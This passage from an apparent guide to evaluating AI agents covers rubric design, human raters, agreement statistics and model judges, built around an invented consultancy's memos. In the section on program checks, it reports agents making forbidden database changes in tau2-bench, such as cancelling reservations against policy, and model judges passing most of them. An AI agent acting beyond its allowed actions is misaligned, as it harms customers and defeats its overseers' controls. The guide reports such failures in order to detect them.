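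Those wins came from rubric totals, which have the same limitation. The rubrics averaged 150 criteria, and Lau and colleagues warn that even a deliverable scoring above 95 out of 100 can be unfit for a client. To interpret the totals, they had to ask bankers which deliverables needed no more than light edits, then find the total that best separated these from the rest. GPT-5.4 exceeded that threshold on 16% of the tasks. A rubric total can therefore support a claim about acceptability only after someone has judged acceptability separately.

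### Choosing and combining the forms

Each form suits a different question.

| Question | Form of judgement |
|---|---|
| Can a client use this memo? | Yes or no, against a written standard |
| Which of two similar agents does better work? | Choice between their memos for the same request |
| What should the developer fix? | Rubric, reported criterion by criterion |
| Has the agent improved since last year? | Scores on an unchanged standard, or comparisons that include last year's memos |

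An evaluation that has to answer several of these questions needs more than one form of judgement. Zhao and colleagues used comparisons to rank the paintings, and paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as fixed points for the scale from 1 to 5. Two different statistical methods gave almost identical scores with the fixed points but diverged substantially without them.

Raters can also give reasons while they compare. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) found that people who marked the errors in two translations side by side agreed with each other more than people who marked each translation alone. Simply choosing the better translation was an efficient way to rank systems, but it led to more ties and left no record of the errors.

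For agent work, a sensible rule is to check first whether each deliverable is acceptable, as in comparisons with a professional's work, but then to compare only those that pass. Evaluators can apply the rubric last, to explain why deliverables lost their comparisons.

The consultancy can apply the rule to its first 30 requests, on which A produced 24 usable memos and B produced 20. Suppose both memos were usable on 16 requests, only A's on eight, only B's on four, and neither on two. Raters then compare the 16 pairs of usable memos, and prefer B's 11 times and A's five times. A is more often usable, but B may write the better memo when both succeed. The 11-to-5 split could easily be luck, since 16 coin tosses come out at least that uneven about one time in five. Before acting on this result, the consultancy should compare more pairs, noting which memo is longer, and use the rubric to find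 out what raters liked about B's.

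## Writing and testing a rubric

A rubric replaces one broad question about a deliverable with several narrower ones. It can help the invented consultancy find out why raters preferred B's memos to A's, if the questions cover things clients care about and different raters answer them the same way. Writing such a rubric usually takes several rounds of drafting and testing, which the firm should finish before it scores the memos in the actual evaluation.

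### From examples to criteria

The consultancy starts with twelve old memos, six that clients acted on and six that they sent back, and keeps them out of the later test. Two consultants compare the good memos with the bad ones and note what made the difference. Criteria written from the clients' requests alone could miss faults that are hard to imagine until somebody has made them.

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar routine at Surge AI, a data company whose experts wrote 1,559 criteria for 75 tasks. Before drafting any criteria, the experts read several models' answers and restated in their own words what the user wanted and why. For example, a user might ask for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. A rubric based only on the literal request would reward a list of beginners' vocabulary,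 which this user wouldn't need.

Writing a rubric is slow. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for agents that search the web and write long reports, has 2,593 criteria for 101 tasks and took over 2,800 hours of human labour. One expert drafted each task and its criteria, a second reviewed them until the two agreed, and a third independently did a final check. The experts were skilled at designing tasks but not necessarily specialists in the subject. At 28 hours per task, the consultancy would need about 830 hours for its 30 requests. It can save most of that time by using the same criteria for every memo and adding only a few facts specific to each request.

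Each criterion should test one thing, so that a "no" has only one meaning. But criteria can be too small. If the consultancy asked separately whether a memo mentions a rent, a deposit and a lease length, a memo could earn all three points while giving bad advice on each. Mehta and colleagues therefore aim for the smallest unit that is still meaningful.

Two criteria in the consultancy's first draft need fixing. "The memo is well researched and clear" combines two qualities and defines neither. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks, calls criteria with these faults "non-atomic" and "subjective". The consultancy replaces this criterion with the first and third criteria in the table below.

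The other bad criterion, "The rent figures are correct", gives the rater nothing to check the figures against. The same study calls this fault "ungrounded". The firm looks up the figure once and writes it into criterion 5, so nobody has to look it up for each memo.

| | Criterion for the invented bakery memo | Points | Needed for a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The memo says whether to open the second shop now, later or not at all. | 4 | Yes |
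| 2 | Every recommendation respects the limits in the brief, including the five-year maximum for leases. | 5 | Yes |
| 3 | Every figure on which the recommendation depends appears in the source cited for it. | 5 | Yes |
| 4 | The memo names at least one development that would change the advice, such as a rent above a stated level. | 3 | Yes |
| 5 | The memo says that shop rents in the district rose by about 4% last year (the city's survey gives 3.8%). | 3 | No |
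| 6 | The memo presents a forecast as an established fact. | −4 | No |

The first four are more exact versions of the firm's definition of a usable memo. The last two help distinguish between memos that pass.

### How points can reverse a ranking

Suppose memo P recommends a ten-year lease but has no other faults. Memo Q respects the five-year limit, but it omits the rise in rents and presents a forecast of customer numbers as fact. The raters' verdicts stay the same in every row of this table.

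| Scoring rule | Memo P | Memo Q |
|---|---|---|
| One point for each of criteria 1 to 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Weighted points, no penalty | 15 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Weighted points and the penalty | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Criteria 1 to 4 needed for a pass | Fails | Passes |

Q leads on the weights, but the penalty puts P ahead, even though the client would never sign the lease P recommends. Raising the lease criterion from 5 points to 8 would restore Q's lead, by 16 to 15, but adding another minor criterion that only P meets could cancel that lead. Making the lease criterion a condition for passing would avoid this problem, whatever the other criteria are worth.

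The problem grows with the length of the rubric. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, examined 60 expert-written rubrics from GDPval and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. On average, a response could fail the essential criterion worth the fewest points and still keep 95% of the total. Ten of the 48 rubrics whose weights they could assess tended to give more points to less essential criteria. A model role-playing five experts judged which criteria were essential, so professionals might disagree with some of its judgements.

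The consultancy can run the same check with people. Five partners mark each criterion as essential or not before seeing its points, and the firm reviews any criterion where their votes conflict with the points.

Weights matter because models often do better on the less important criteria. *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) tested three models on five difficult clinical cases. The models met 80–90% of the lowest-weighted criteria but only 32–42% of the highest-weighted ones, so counting the criteria they met without weighting them would have overstated their performance.

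A rubric should penalize only content that does more harm than omitting it would. Under criterion 6, a memo loses four points for presenting a forecast as a fact but none for leaving the forecast out. More serious failures should also lose more points. *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about women's health, deducts five points for each safety failure and one for each formatting failure, so a dangerous answer can't score well just because it is well formatted.

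Setting too many conditions for passing causes a different problem, because an agent that rarely misses any one criterion can still fail often. If an agent meets each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all four of the consultancy's conditions 81% of the time, but would meet all of 20 such conditions only 36% of the time. In the benchmark by Mehta and colleagues, where a pass requires meeting every criterion, the best model passed 40.4% of the tasks in June 2026. An evaluator should make a criterion a condition for passing only if failing it would make the deliverable unusable.

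### Two levels or three

Raters can mark each criterion as met or not met, or they can have a third option for partly met. Sharma and colleagues tried both and compared the verdicts of three model judges with those of nine human experts. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.72 to 0.76 with two options and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Some of that drop was expected, because a third option creates more ways to disagree. Partial credit raised each agent's score by six to eight percentage points but left the ranking of the three agents unchanged.

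Two levels are therefore the safer default. A third is worth adding if the evaluator can describe the middle level exactly and would act on it. For criterion 4, the consultancy might define "partly" as naming a development without saying how large it would have to be. It could also split the criterion into two yes-or-no questions, which would give the developer the same information.

### Trying the rubric out

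The two consultants now score the twelve old memos separately. In this invented trial, they disagree about criterion 6 on five memos. One counts "rents will rise by 5%" as a forecast presented as a fact, while the other accepts it if the next sentence names the forecaster. The firm adds "without saying that it is a forecast" to the criterion, with one example of a forecast presented as a fact and one of an acceptable forecast. All twelve memos meet criterion 1, so it doesn't distinguish good memos from bad ones. The firm keeps it because a memo that failed it would be useless, but could drop an optional criterion with the same result.

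Mehta and colleagues add a useful test for rubrics that a model judge will apply. The rubric's writer scores an answer by hand and checks that the judge agrees, then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. This exposed a flaw in a criterion that a poem should avoid alliteration, because the judge objected to the words "his heart". The writer fixed the criterion by defining the kind of alliteration that counted. The consultancy can test criterion 2 by changing a five-year lease to ten years in a good memo and checking whether the judge's verdict changes.

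Asking a model to review the rubric is less reliable. Aich and colleagues planted known faults in rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name them. It was right 56.7% of the time, and it recognised only 18% of the sound rubrics as sound.

Once the raters agree and the verdicts make sense, the firm freezes the rubric's wording, points, conditions and examples under a version number, for the same reason it fixed its definition of good work.

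### What to leave to a program

A program should check anything that is exactly defined and can be verified from the files or logs. For the consultancy, this includes whether the memo opens and fits on two pages, whether its links work, and whether the tables add up. Raters are slower at such checks and sometimes forget them. In *LH-Bench*, by Gupta and Chandwani (2026), agents turn design files into working web pages. Programs check that the pages build and load, and model judges compare their appearance with the design.

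A program can also check what the agent did, which a rater may overlook if the conversation reads well. Im (2026) studied this in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* using tau2-bench, where agents handle customer requests for an airline or a shop and can change records in a database. Two models attempted 90 tasks repeatedly, with and without extra safeguards, producing 2,160 episodes. The benchmark's own ("native") scoring checks the final database and the required actions against an answer key. Im also had a model judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read each transcript and pass or fail the episode.

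When the judge assessed the same episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with native scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. Nearly all the disagreements were among the 1,007 episodes that native scoring had failed, of which the judge passed 929.

To find out which verdicts were right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes without seeing any automated verdict. In 11 of them, the agent had made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a reservation against the airline's policy. The judge passed 10 or 11 of these, depending on whether it saw the whole transcript and the policy. A simple rule that didn't use a model caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a database change with whether one had occurred.

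The rule's perfect result is less impressive than it sounds, because Im counted an episode among the 11 only if an unexpected change had occurred, which is what the rule detects. The rule caught 24 of all 53 episodes in which the annotators faulted the agent's decision about changing the data. Most of the episodes it missed required a change, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. The rule also requires someone to specify in advance whether each task calls for a change.

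A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, still passed six of the 11 forbidden changes. When given the policy document, it caught all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that the annotators had found entirely correct. The simple rule failed only two of those 55.

If its agents can send email, the consultancy should have a program search the logs for memos sent before a partner approved them. The account manager still has to judge whether the advice suits the client.

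### First and later scores

OpenAI's HealthBench, from 2025, is the best-known rubric benchmark in medicine. According to Mehta and colleagues, it has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists accuracy, safety, communication and appropriate escalation among the qualities assessed. HealthBench Hard is a difficult subset, and HealthBench Professional is a later benchmark for clinical work.

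| Benchmark | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| ResearchRubrics, without partial credit | Gemini Deep Research 61.5%, OpenAI Deep Research 59.7%, Perplexity Deep Research 48.7% | Kimi K3 with search tools 58.0% (September 2026) |
| HealthBench Hard | Top score 32% | GPT-5.6 Terra 32.7% (June 2026, adjusted for length) |
| HealthBench Professional | GPT-5.4 48.1%, physicians 43.7% | GPT-5.6 Sol 60.5% (July 2026, adjusted for length) |

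The early scores are now mainly of historical interest, but few newer ones are directly comparable. The Kimi K3 result comes from *Dr.Credit* (2026), which supplied its own tools to the model and copied the older systems' scores from the original paper. In November 2026, *DRBench Pro* (2026) still quoted results for the same three systems. The table is therefore not evidence that research agents have stopped improving.

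The similar scores on HealthBench Hard are misleading too. LLM Reference, a website that collects benchmark results, lists GPT-5.6 Terra at 34.3% before the adjustment for length. The early top score of 32% did not include that adjustment. For HealthBench Professional, LLM Reference warns that scores from OpenAI and Anthropic are not comparable because the companies score differently.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that the physicians earned less than half the points even with unlimited time and internet access, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that 40% of an answer is wrong. The consultancy should likewise score some of its own consultants' memos before deciding what total counts as good.

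### Experts, models or both

Models can draft criteria in seconds, but they tend to miss what professionals object to. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*, compared three ways of writing rubrics for charts and research paper abstracts. A model wrote the first set from the instructions alone, and people wrote the second. For the third, people edited an agent's drafts, changed its plans and sent it comments, and after each round a model turned these actions into criteria that the people could correct.

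The researchers then applied the rubrics to the agent's first drafts, which people had gone on to revise.

| Rubric | Average score, abstracts | Average score, charts |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a model alone | 98.3% | 88.7% |
| Developed through work with the agent | 82.3% | 66.4% |

Judged by the model's rubric, abstracts that people still wanted to change had almost no room for improvement. Rubrics written by people alone caught about as many failures in the abstracts as the interactive ones did, but fewer in the charts. Wang and colleagues suspect that the people who wrote the chart rubrics had less training and motivation than the PhD students who wrote the abstract rubrics. The comparison was also uneven because each person wrote one general rubric for all 20 tasks.

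The interactive rubrics also had a built-in advantage. Their criteria came partly from people's corrections to the same drafts, so the drafts were bound to fail some of them. Around 70% of the criteria also appeared in most other users' rubrics for the same task, and the rest reflected personal taste.

The consultancy can use this method if several partners edit drafts from both agents and it keeps only the criteria that most partners share. It should then test the agents on new requests. It should also be careful about letting a model polish the criteria. When Sharma and colleagues had a model expand their experts' criteria, agreement between human and model judges fell by 15 to 22 percentage points. Short examples chosen by people raised agreement by one to four points.

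Expert knowledge helps most when the criteria refer to things a judge can observe. Gupta and Chandwani found that chance-corrected agreement between model judges on the same 92 runs was 0.46 with rubrics written by a model and 0.60 with rubrics written by front-end engineers. One of the engineers' criteria was whether the agent had created a file of shared design values before building the components.

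### What rubrics are good for, and what they miss

A rubric lets other people check the reasons for a score. If agent A's developer disputes a score, the firm can point to the "no" on criterion 3 and open the cited report. Scores for separate criteria also help the developer decide what to fix. In *ResearchRubrics*, agents rarely failed on clear communication, but about half of their failures involved requirements the user had left unstated or information the agents had not combined properly.

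The main objection to a rubric is that it covers only what its writers thought of. Suppose B's memo suggests that the bakery rent a market stall for three months before signing any lease. The client may value that idea more than anything else in the memo, but it earns no points. The consultancy can ask raters to record such merits and give a separate overall verdict. If the idea keeps proving useful, the consultancy can add a criterion for testing demand cheaply to the next version of the rubric and score both agents again.

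Broader criteria would leave more room for good ideas, but they rely more on the judge's knowledge and are worse at catching mistakes. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted single medical errors in otherwise unchanged answers and scored both versions with the same rubric. On HealthBench, the original answer won 59.9% of the time, counting ties as half, where guessing would give 50%. Criteria written for a particular question were somewhat better at detecting the errors than general ones, though most errors still left the score unchanged.

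Although the errors were artificial, clinicians who reviewed a sample judged in 80% of their reviews that the error could change a diagnosis or treatment. Wrong doses were among the hardest errors for the rubrics to detect, because nobody can list every wrong dose in advance.

A separate fact check catches some of the errors the rubric misses. Farrow and colleagues took 380 pairs of answers, each an original and a version with a planted error, that the rubric had scored the same, and had a model check each claim against web searches. The model flagged the planted error in about 78% of the pairs, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, so a person would have to review the flags. Criterion 3 in the consultancy's rubric also covers errors nobody foresaw, because the checker opens the source for every important figure.

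## Choosing, briefing and checking human raters

The invented consultancy could ask its partners, its clients or people hired online to judge the memos against the rubric. The choice matters because its partners and clients ranked the long and short bakery memos in opposite order.

### Who should judge what

A rater must be able to recognise the quality being judged. Crowdsourcing, paying many people online for small tasks, works for simple jobs such as labelling images. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that it fails where a judgement requires specialist knowledge, such as whether health advice is clinically appropriate. A lawyer should also be the one to decide whether the bakery could get out of a lease early. The bakery's finance director, or an account manager who knows her well, should judge whether the memo lets her make up her mind. If the firm also wrote leaflets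 for the bakery's customers, members of the public would judge their clarity better than the partners, who already know what the leaflets mean.

Experts can disagree. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared ten pairs of research reports written by AI. Two experts who judged the same pair chose the same report only 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### Where writers and general readers disagreed

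In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) gave the same texts to experts and general readers. They hired 28 writers from leading US master's programmes in creative writing to imitate 50 celebrated authors in passages of up to 450 words. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions, including 20 sample passages per author. For 30 living authors, they also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on each author's complete works.

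The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose the better written of two passages, one by a human and one by an AI, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. The study collected 10,920 judgements, including answers to a second question about style.

| Share of choices that favoured the AI passage on writing quality | Writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
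| Models with instructions only | 27% | 57% |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on the author | 58% | 70% |

General readers preferred the models in the first row to the human writers, but a publisher who asked only writers would have rejected those models.

That row follows from the published odds ratios, 0.13 for the writers and 1.82 for the general readers. The writers chose the human passage about 2.8 times as often as the AI passage, not almost eight times as often, as 0.13 might suggest. The odds ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. Because every vote for one passage is a vote against the other, it equals the square of the ratio of AI votes to human votes.

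The two groups also gave different reasons. General readers praised passages that flowed well or were easy to follow, while writers discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and the imagery (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*). One general reader complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for long sentences. The complaint is valid evidence of what that reader enjoys, but a poor guide to whether the passage resembles Wallace.

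The writers' verdicts were not neutral either. The writers came from the same kind of programme as the people whose work they judged, and may have rewarded habits that such programmes teach. They also tended to reject the passages that an AI detector scored as most clearly AI-written, so some of them may have recognised the AI's style and marked it down. The models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

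### Recruiting and briefing

Approval ratings on recruitment platforms are weak evidence that somebody will read carefully. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label Reddit posts, and admitted only people with a long record and an approval rate of at least 98%. Several still labelled posts without reading them. The researchers explain that many employers on the platform approve bad work for fear of getting bad reviews. When they discarded those workers' labels and had the posts labelled again, agreement rose from 0.746 to 0.866 in one batch and from 0.710 to 0.908 in another.

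A trial on the actual task is a better way to select raters, but candidates shouldn't be scored only on their agreement with other raters. Scoring them that way also excludes careful people with unusual views, which raises agreement even if the labels don't improve.

The consultancy can choose eight old memos on which its partners agree after checking the facts. Each new rater marks all eight alone and then sees the partners' verdicts and reasons. A new rater who is the only one to overlook the limit on leases needs more training, but if four out of five new raters disagree with the partners about the same memo, the wording of a criterion is probably at fault.

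For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues gave evaluators videos and written guidance on typical AI faults, such as unreadable text inside images. They also told evaluators to forgive small flaws in an agent's work if the professional's version had similar ones. Without that rule, evaluators looking for AI faults could easily hold the agent to a higher standard than the professional.

### Running the ratings

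Raters should not know who wrote each memo. The consultancy can put every memo into the same template, delete names and file metadata, and shuffle the order for each rater. In side-by-side comparisons, it should randomise which memo is on the left. Raters may still recognise an agent by its style, as GDPval's graders sometimes could, so the consultancy should ask them at the end to guess the source of each memo. If they pick out the agent's memo in 45 of 50 pairs, the blinding has failed, and the consultancy needs to check whether their verdicts depend on their guesses.

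Time limits keep costs down, but good work can take longer to judge than bad work. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues gave evaluators up to 20 minutes to compare an agent's project with a professional's. Evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average. They could stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw, and in 2025 most projects had obvious ones. The researchers expect evaluations to take longer as agents improve. A minimum time is useful too. Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded readers who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison.

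They paid general readers about $15 an hour and writers $75 for every ten quality comparisons. Paying per item rewards speed, so the consultancy would do better to pay outside raters by the hour. It would also do well to reserve time in its partners' diaries, because partners who rate memos between meetings may be no more careful than underpaid outside raters.

Some items should appear twice, to show how consistent each rater is. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) had five experts rate an agent's answers to 30 questions and repeated five of the questions. On average, the experts gave the same score as before 82% of the time.

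Some items should have a known verdict. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), six medical experts each rated 200 answers, and every set had 15 control items. The consultancy could add five memos to each rater's 30: three repeats, one known to be sound and one that recommends a forbidden ten-year lease. The known verdicts should rest on facts, or the firm may dismiss a rater for having different taste.

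### Raters who use AI without saying so

A rater can ask a chatbot which of two memos is better and copy its answer. The rating then comes from a model that nobody chose or tested as a judge.

Xu and Malkin (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026) looked for hidden AI use among 250 paid participants in a survey about drones in July and August 2025. They recorded copying, pasting and typing, and flagged people who copied questions and pasted in long answers, or who admitted using AI. On the five-minute version of the survey, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific, a platform popular with researchers, and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. The flags are not proof, because nobody knows for certain which answers came from AI, but several common safeguards did poorly at identifying the flagged participants.

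| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| Asking at the end whether people had used AI | Nobody on Prolific said yes; 38.8% on Mechanical Turk did |
| Asking people beforehand not to use AI (Prolific) | No use among 50 people, against four of 50 without the request |
| Blocking copy and paste (Mechanical Turk) | At least 27.5% may still have used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers |
| A reading comprehension question | 67.4% of suspected users answered correctly, against 90.9% of others |
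| Completion time | Suspected users were slower, with a median of 607 seconds against 372 |

The difference between four people and none could be luck, but a request is easy to make. The difference in completion times could also be luck, but it doesn't support the common assumption that people who use AI finish sooner. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of the 44 who had noticed AI-written answers, 28 had treated unusually fast completion as a sign of AI use. Checking for fast completion may catch careless people, but it will miss anyone who waits for a chatbot to reply.

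Both studies concern written answers. A rater who only clicks on the better memo leaves less evidence of AI use, which is a good reason to also require a short explanation that refers to particular passages. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran such explanations through an AI detector and excluded people whose explanations it flagged. This check has limits, because in their own experiment the same detector missed 97% of the passages written by fine-tuned models.

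AI suggestions can influence raters even when the rater makes the final decision. In an experiment with 410 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that people who saw a model's suggested labels moved their own labels towards the suggestions. They were no faster, but felt more confident. When the researchers graded models against these labels, accuracy scores for some labels rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent's scores could rise in the same way if its raters consult a similar model.

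The consultancy should tell raters exactly what they may use, such as a search engine for checking sources. It can also have each rater mark a few memos in a supervised room and compare the verdicts and reasons with those the rater gives at home.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Suppose two partners read the same 100 memos. Both accept 70 and both reject 10, so their raw agreement is 80%. Of the remaining 20, each partner accepts 10 that the other rejects.

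Some of this agreement would occur even if neither of them read a word. Each partner accepts 80 memos in 100. If they gave out their verdicts at random at that rate, both would accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the memos and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters get from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

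A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two raters.

Separate figures for accepted and rejected memos are often more useful. When one partner accepts a memo, the other agrees 87.5% of the time, but when one rejects a memo, the other agrees only half the time. If the firm mainly wants to catch bad memos, the figure for rejections matters more.

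Krippendorff's alpha divides the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected by chance, and subtracts the result from 1. For the two partners, it gives almost the same value as kappa. James (2026) explains in *Counting on Consensus* that alpha has the advantage of also working with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with scales on which 6 is closer to 7 than to 2.

For scores on a continuous scale, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. Its several versions can give very different results. If one partner gives three memos 5, 6 and 7 and another gives them 7, 8 and 9, the correlation is 1 in the version that ignores a constant difference between raters and 0.33 in the version that counts it. The first version suits ranking memos that both partners have read, while the second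 is the right one if each memo will have a single reader and needs a 7 to pass.

James warns against fixed thresholds such as "above 0.6 is good", because the values depend on the task and on how common each verdict is. When nearly all items get the same verdict, kappa can be close to zero even when raters rarely disagree. *AdversaBench* (2026) traces this paradox to a 1990 paper by Feinstein and Cicchetti.

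In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checked labels that were nearly all correct. They agreed 92.6% of the time, but their kappa was 0.067, so the researchers preferred an adjusted kappa of 0.853. With two possible verdicts, the adjusted kappa is twice the raw agreement minus 1, so it adds no evidence that the experts could recognise the rare errors, which only agreement on those errors would show.

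### What the Remote Labor Index's 94.4% means

The same problem affects benchmarks that agents almost always fail. If two evaluators each accept 3% of deliverables at random, they agree on 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03 = 94.2% of them.

Mazeika and colleagues reported 94.4% agreement on the Remote Labor Index when the best agent completed 2.5% of projects. They don't give a formula or a kappa. Scale Labs describes the figure as "achieved using a majority vote from three independent evaluators". It's unclear whether this means agreement among the evaluators or agreement with the majority.

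Suppose the 94.4% is the share of pairs of evaluators who agreed on whether to accept a deliverable. Kappa then depends on how often individual evaluators accepted work, which neither source reports. If they accepted 3% of deliverables, kappa would be 0.04, and if they accepted 5%, it would be 0.41. So the evaluators could have hardly ever accepted the same work, or they could have agreed moderately. The team's target of at least 85% agreement while it was improving the instructions was also undemanding, since evaluators could have reached 100% by rejecting everything without reading it.

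There is better evidence that the low score was roughly right. The researchers reviewed every deliverable that evaluators had accepted, then rechecked one comparison from each of 50 random projects and found no wrongly rejected work. Finding no errors in 50 checks is still statistically consistent with up to 5.8% of rejections being wrong, so an agent that scored 2.5% could have a true score of about 8%. When evaluators compared two agents' work, with the option of calling it equal, they agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance, and made opposite choices only 5.9% of the time.

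The acceptance rate has since changed. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety reported a rate of 15.8% for one agent. At that rate, chance agreement would be about 73%, and 94.4% agreement would be impressive. But the 94.4% figure dates from 2025, and Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as deliverables became more complex.

### Mistakes and differences of view

Agreement measures show how much raters disagree but not why. If a rater often changes a verdict on second reading, some of that rater's disagreement with others must be noise. But in the study by Granqvist and colleagues, the experts also disagreed systematically. One expert scored 1 of 30 answers as doing less than the agent's job required, while another gave that score to 13 of the same 30. The researchers concluded that the experts had interpreted the rubric differently.

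Asking raters for their reasons helps to separate the causes of their disagreement. Two weeks later, the invented firm has its two partners reread the 20 memos they disagreed on, mixed with others, and then explain their verdicts.

| What the firm finds | Memos | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| A partner reverses the first verdict | 6 | Counts the split as noise and adds a third reader |
| A partner had missed a fact, such as the length of a lease | 5 | Corrects the verdict |
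| The partners understood a criterion differently | 3 | Rewrites the criterion and has the memos marked again |
| They agree on the facts and the criterion but still differ | 6 | Reports the split |

The partners should write down their own verdicts before discussing the memos, because a junior partner may give way to a senior one. The firm should also calculate agreement from these initial verdicts, because resolving every difference brings agreement to 100% however low it was at first. When two researchers sorted the drone survey's answers by theme for Xu and Malkin, their agreement was 0.65 before they resolved their differences and 100% afterwards.

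Raters often disagree along group lines, as the writers and the general readers did. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found that people who read AI fiction fall into distinct types. One type, mostly lay readers, values rich language and accessible text. This helps explain why earlier studies with different readers reached opposite conclusions about AI writing. Random mistakes wouldn't split raters by group, but carelessness can, for instance if one group is paid less per item and hurries. The firm can be more confident that a difference is real if it persists with new raters from the same groups and the reasons they give are consistent with it.

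### Combining the verdicts

Suppose five raters judge 20 memos from each of two agents, A and B. Each memo from A gets three acceptances and two rejections. All five raters accept 12 of B's memos and reject the other eight.

| Rule | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| A majority accepts the memo | 100% | 60% |
| Average share of raters who accept | 60% | 60% |
| All five accept the memo | 0% | 60% |

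Majority voting turns A's narrow wins into a perfect score. The effect was milder in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's writing experiment. Individual writers preferred the human passage to the prompted models' in about 73% of their choices, but the majority of three writers preferred it in 82.7% of pairs. The rule for ties also matters. Granqvist and colleagues gave a tied answer the lowest of the scores, while Mazeika and colleagues recorded a three-way split between two agents as a draw.

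Majority voting is cheap and reduces the effect of random slips, but the other raters can outvote the one who noticed the ten-year lease. Adjudication, in which another person reviews and decides the disputed items, is better for facts like this because the adjudicator can check the client's file. On matters of taste, adjudication just gives one person's preference the final say.

Reporting the spread keeps information that both methods discard. If two of five clients would send a memo back, the firm may want a partner to speak to the client first. James also argues that disagreement is more than noise and that combining labels can erase legitimate differences. The main objection is that some disagreement comes from mistakes, and an evaluator who treats it all as diversity has little reason to correct those mistakes or fix a vague rubric.

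Small panels are also an unreliable measure of opinion. If only 40% of clients would accept a memo, most of a random panel of five would still accept it about a third of the time. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* recommends spending on more items when the goal is to match the majority, and says capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten raters per item.

It makes sense for the consultancy to adjudicate the questions about leases and sources, and to report how the raters split on tone and length. In both cases it should keep every individual verdict so that someone who prefers another rule can apply it later.

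## Using a language model as a judge

A partner at the fictional consultancy would need 333 hours to judge 1,000 memos at 20 minutes each. A language model could judge them all the same day for a few euros. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with experts almost as often as experts agreed with one another. But a model judge can repeat the same mistake on every memo, so the firm has to measure its errors before relying on its verdicts.

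### What the judge reads

A model judge receives a prompt and returns a verdict. The consultancy's prompt contains the client's request, the limits the client has stated, the memo and one criterion from the rubric. The judge must quote the passage that settles whether the memo meets the criterion, then answer yes or no. A person who doubts the verdict can start by checking the quoted passage.

The judge can assess only what the evaluator gives it. Converting a memo to plain text removes the charts and layout, so a judge of appearance needs images of the rendered pages. The judge needs the cited report to check whether a figure appears in it, and the trajectory to assess the agent's conduct. Even with the transcript, though, a judge in the tau2-bench study passed most of the forbidden changes.

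Long trajectories are easier to judge when the rubric describes behaviour. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses weighted items to score which values an agent's actions reflect. For each item, the rubric describes the behaviour that earns a 2, a 1 or a 0.

The wording of the prompt also affects how strictly a model grades. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) reports that models run locally were often too lenient when grading research plans. Telling the grader to list a plan's weaknesses first made it stricter and brought its grades closer to those of larger models.

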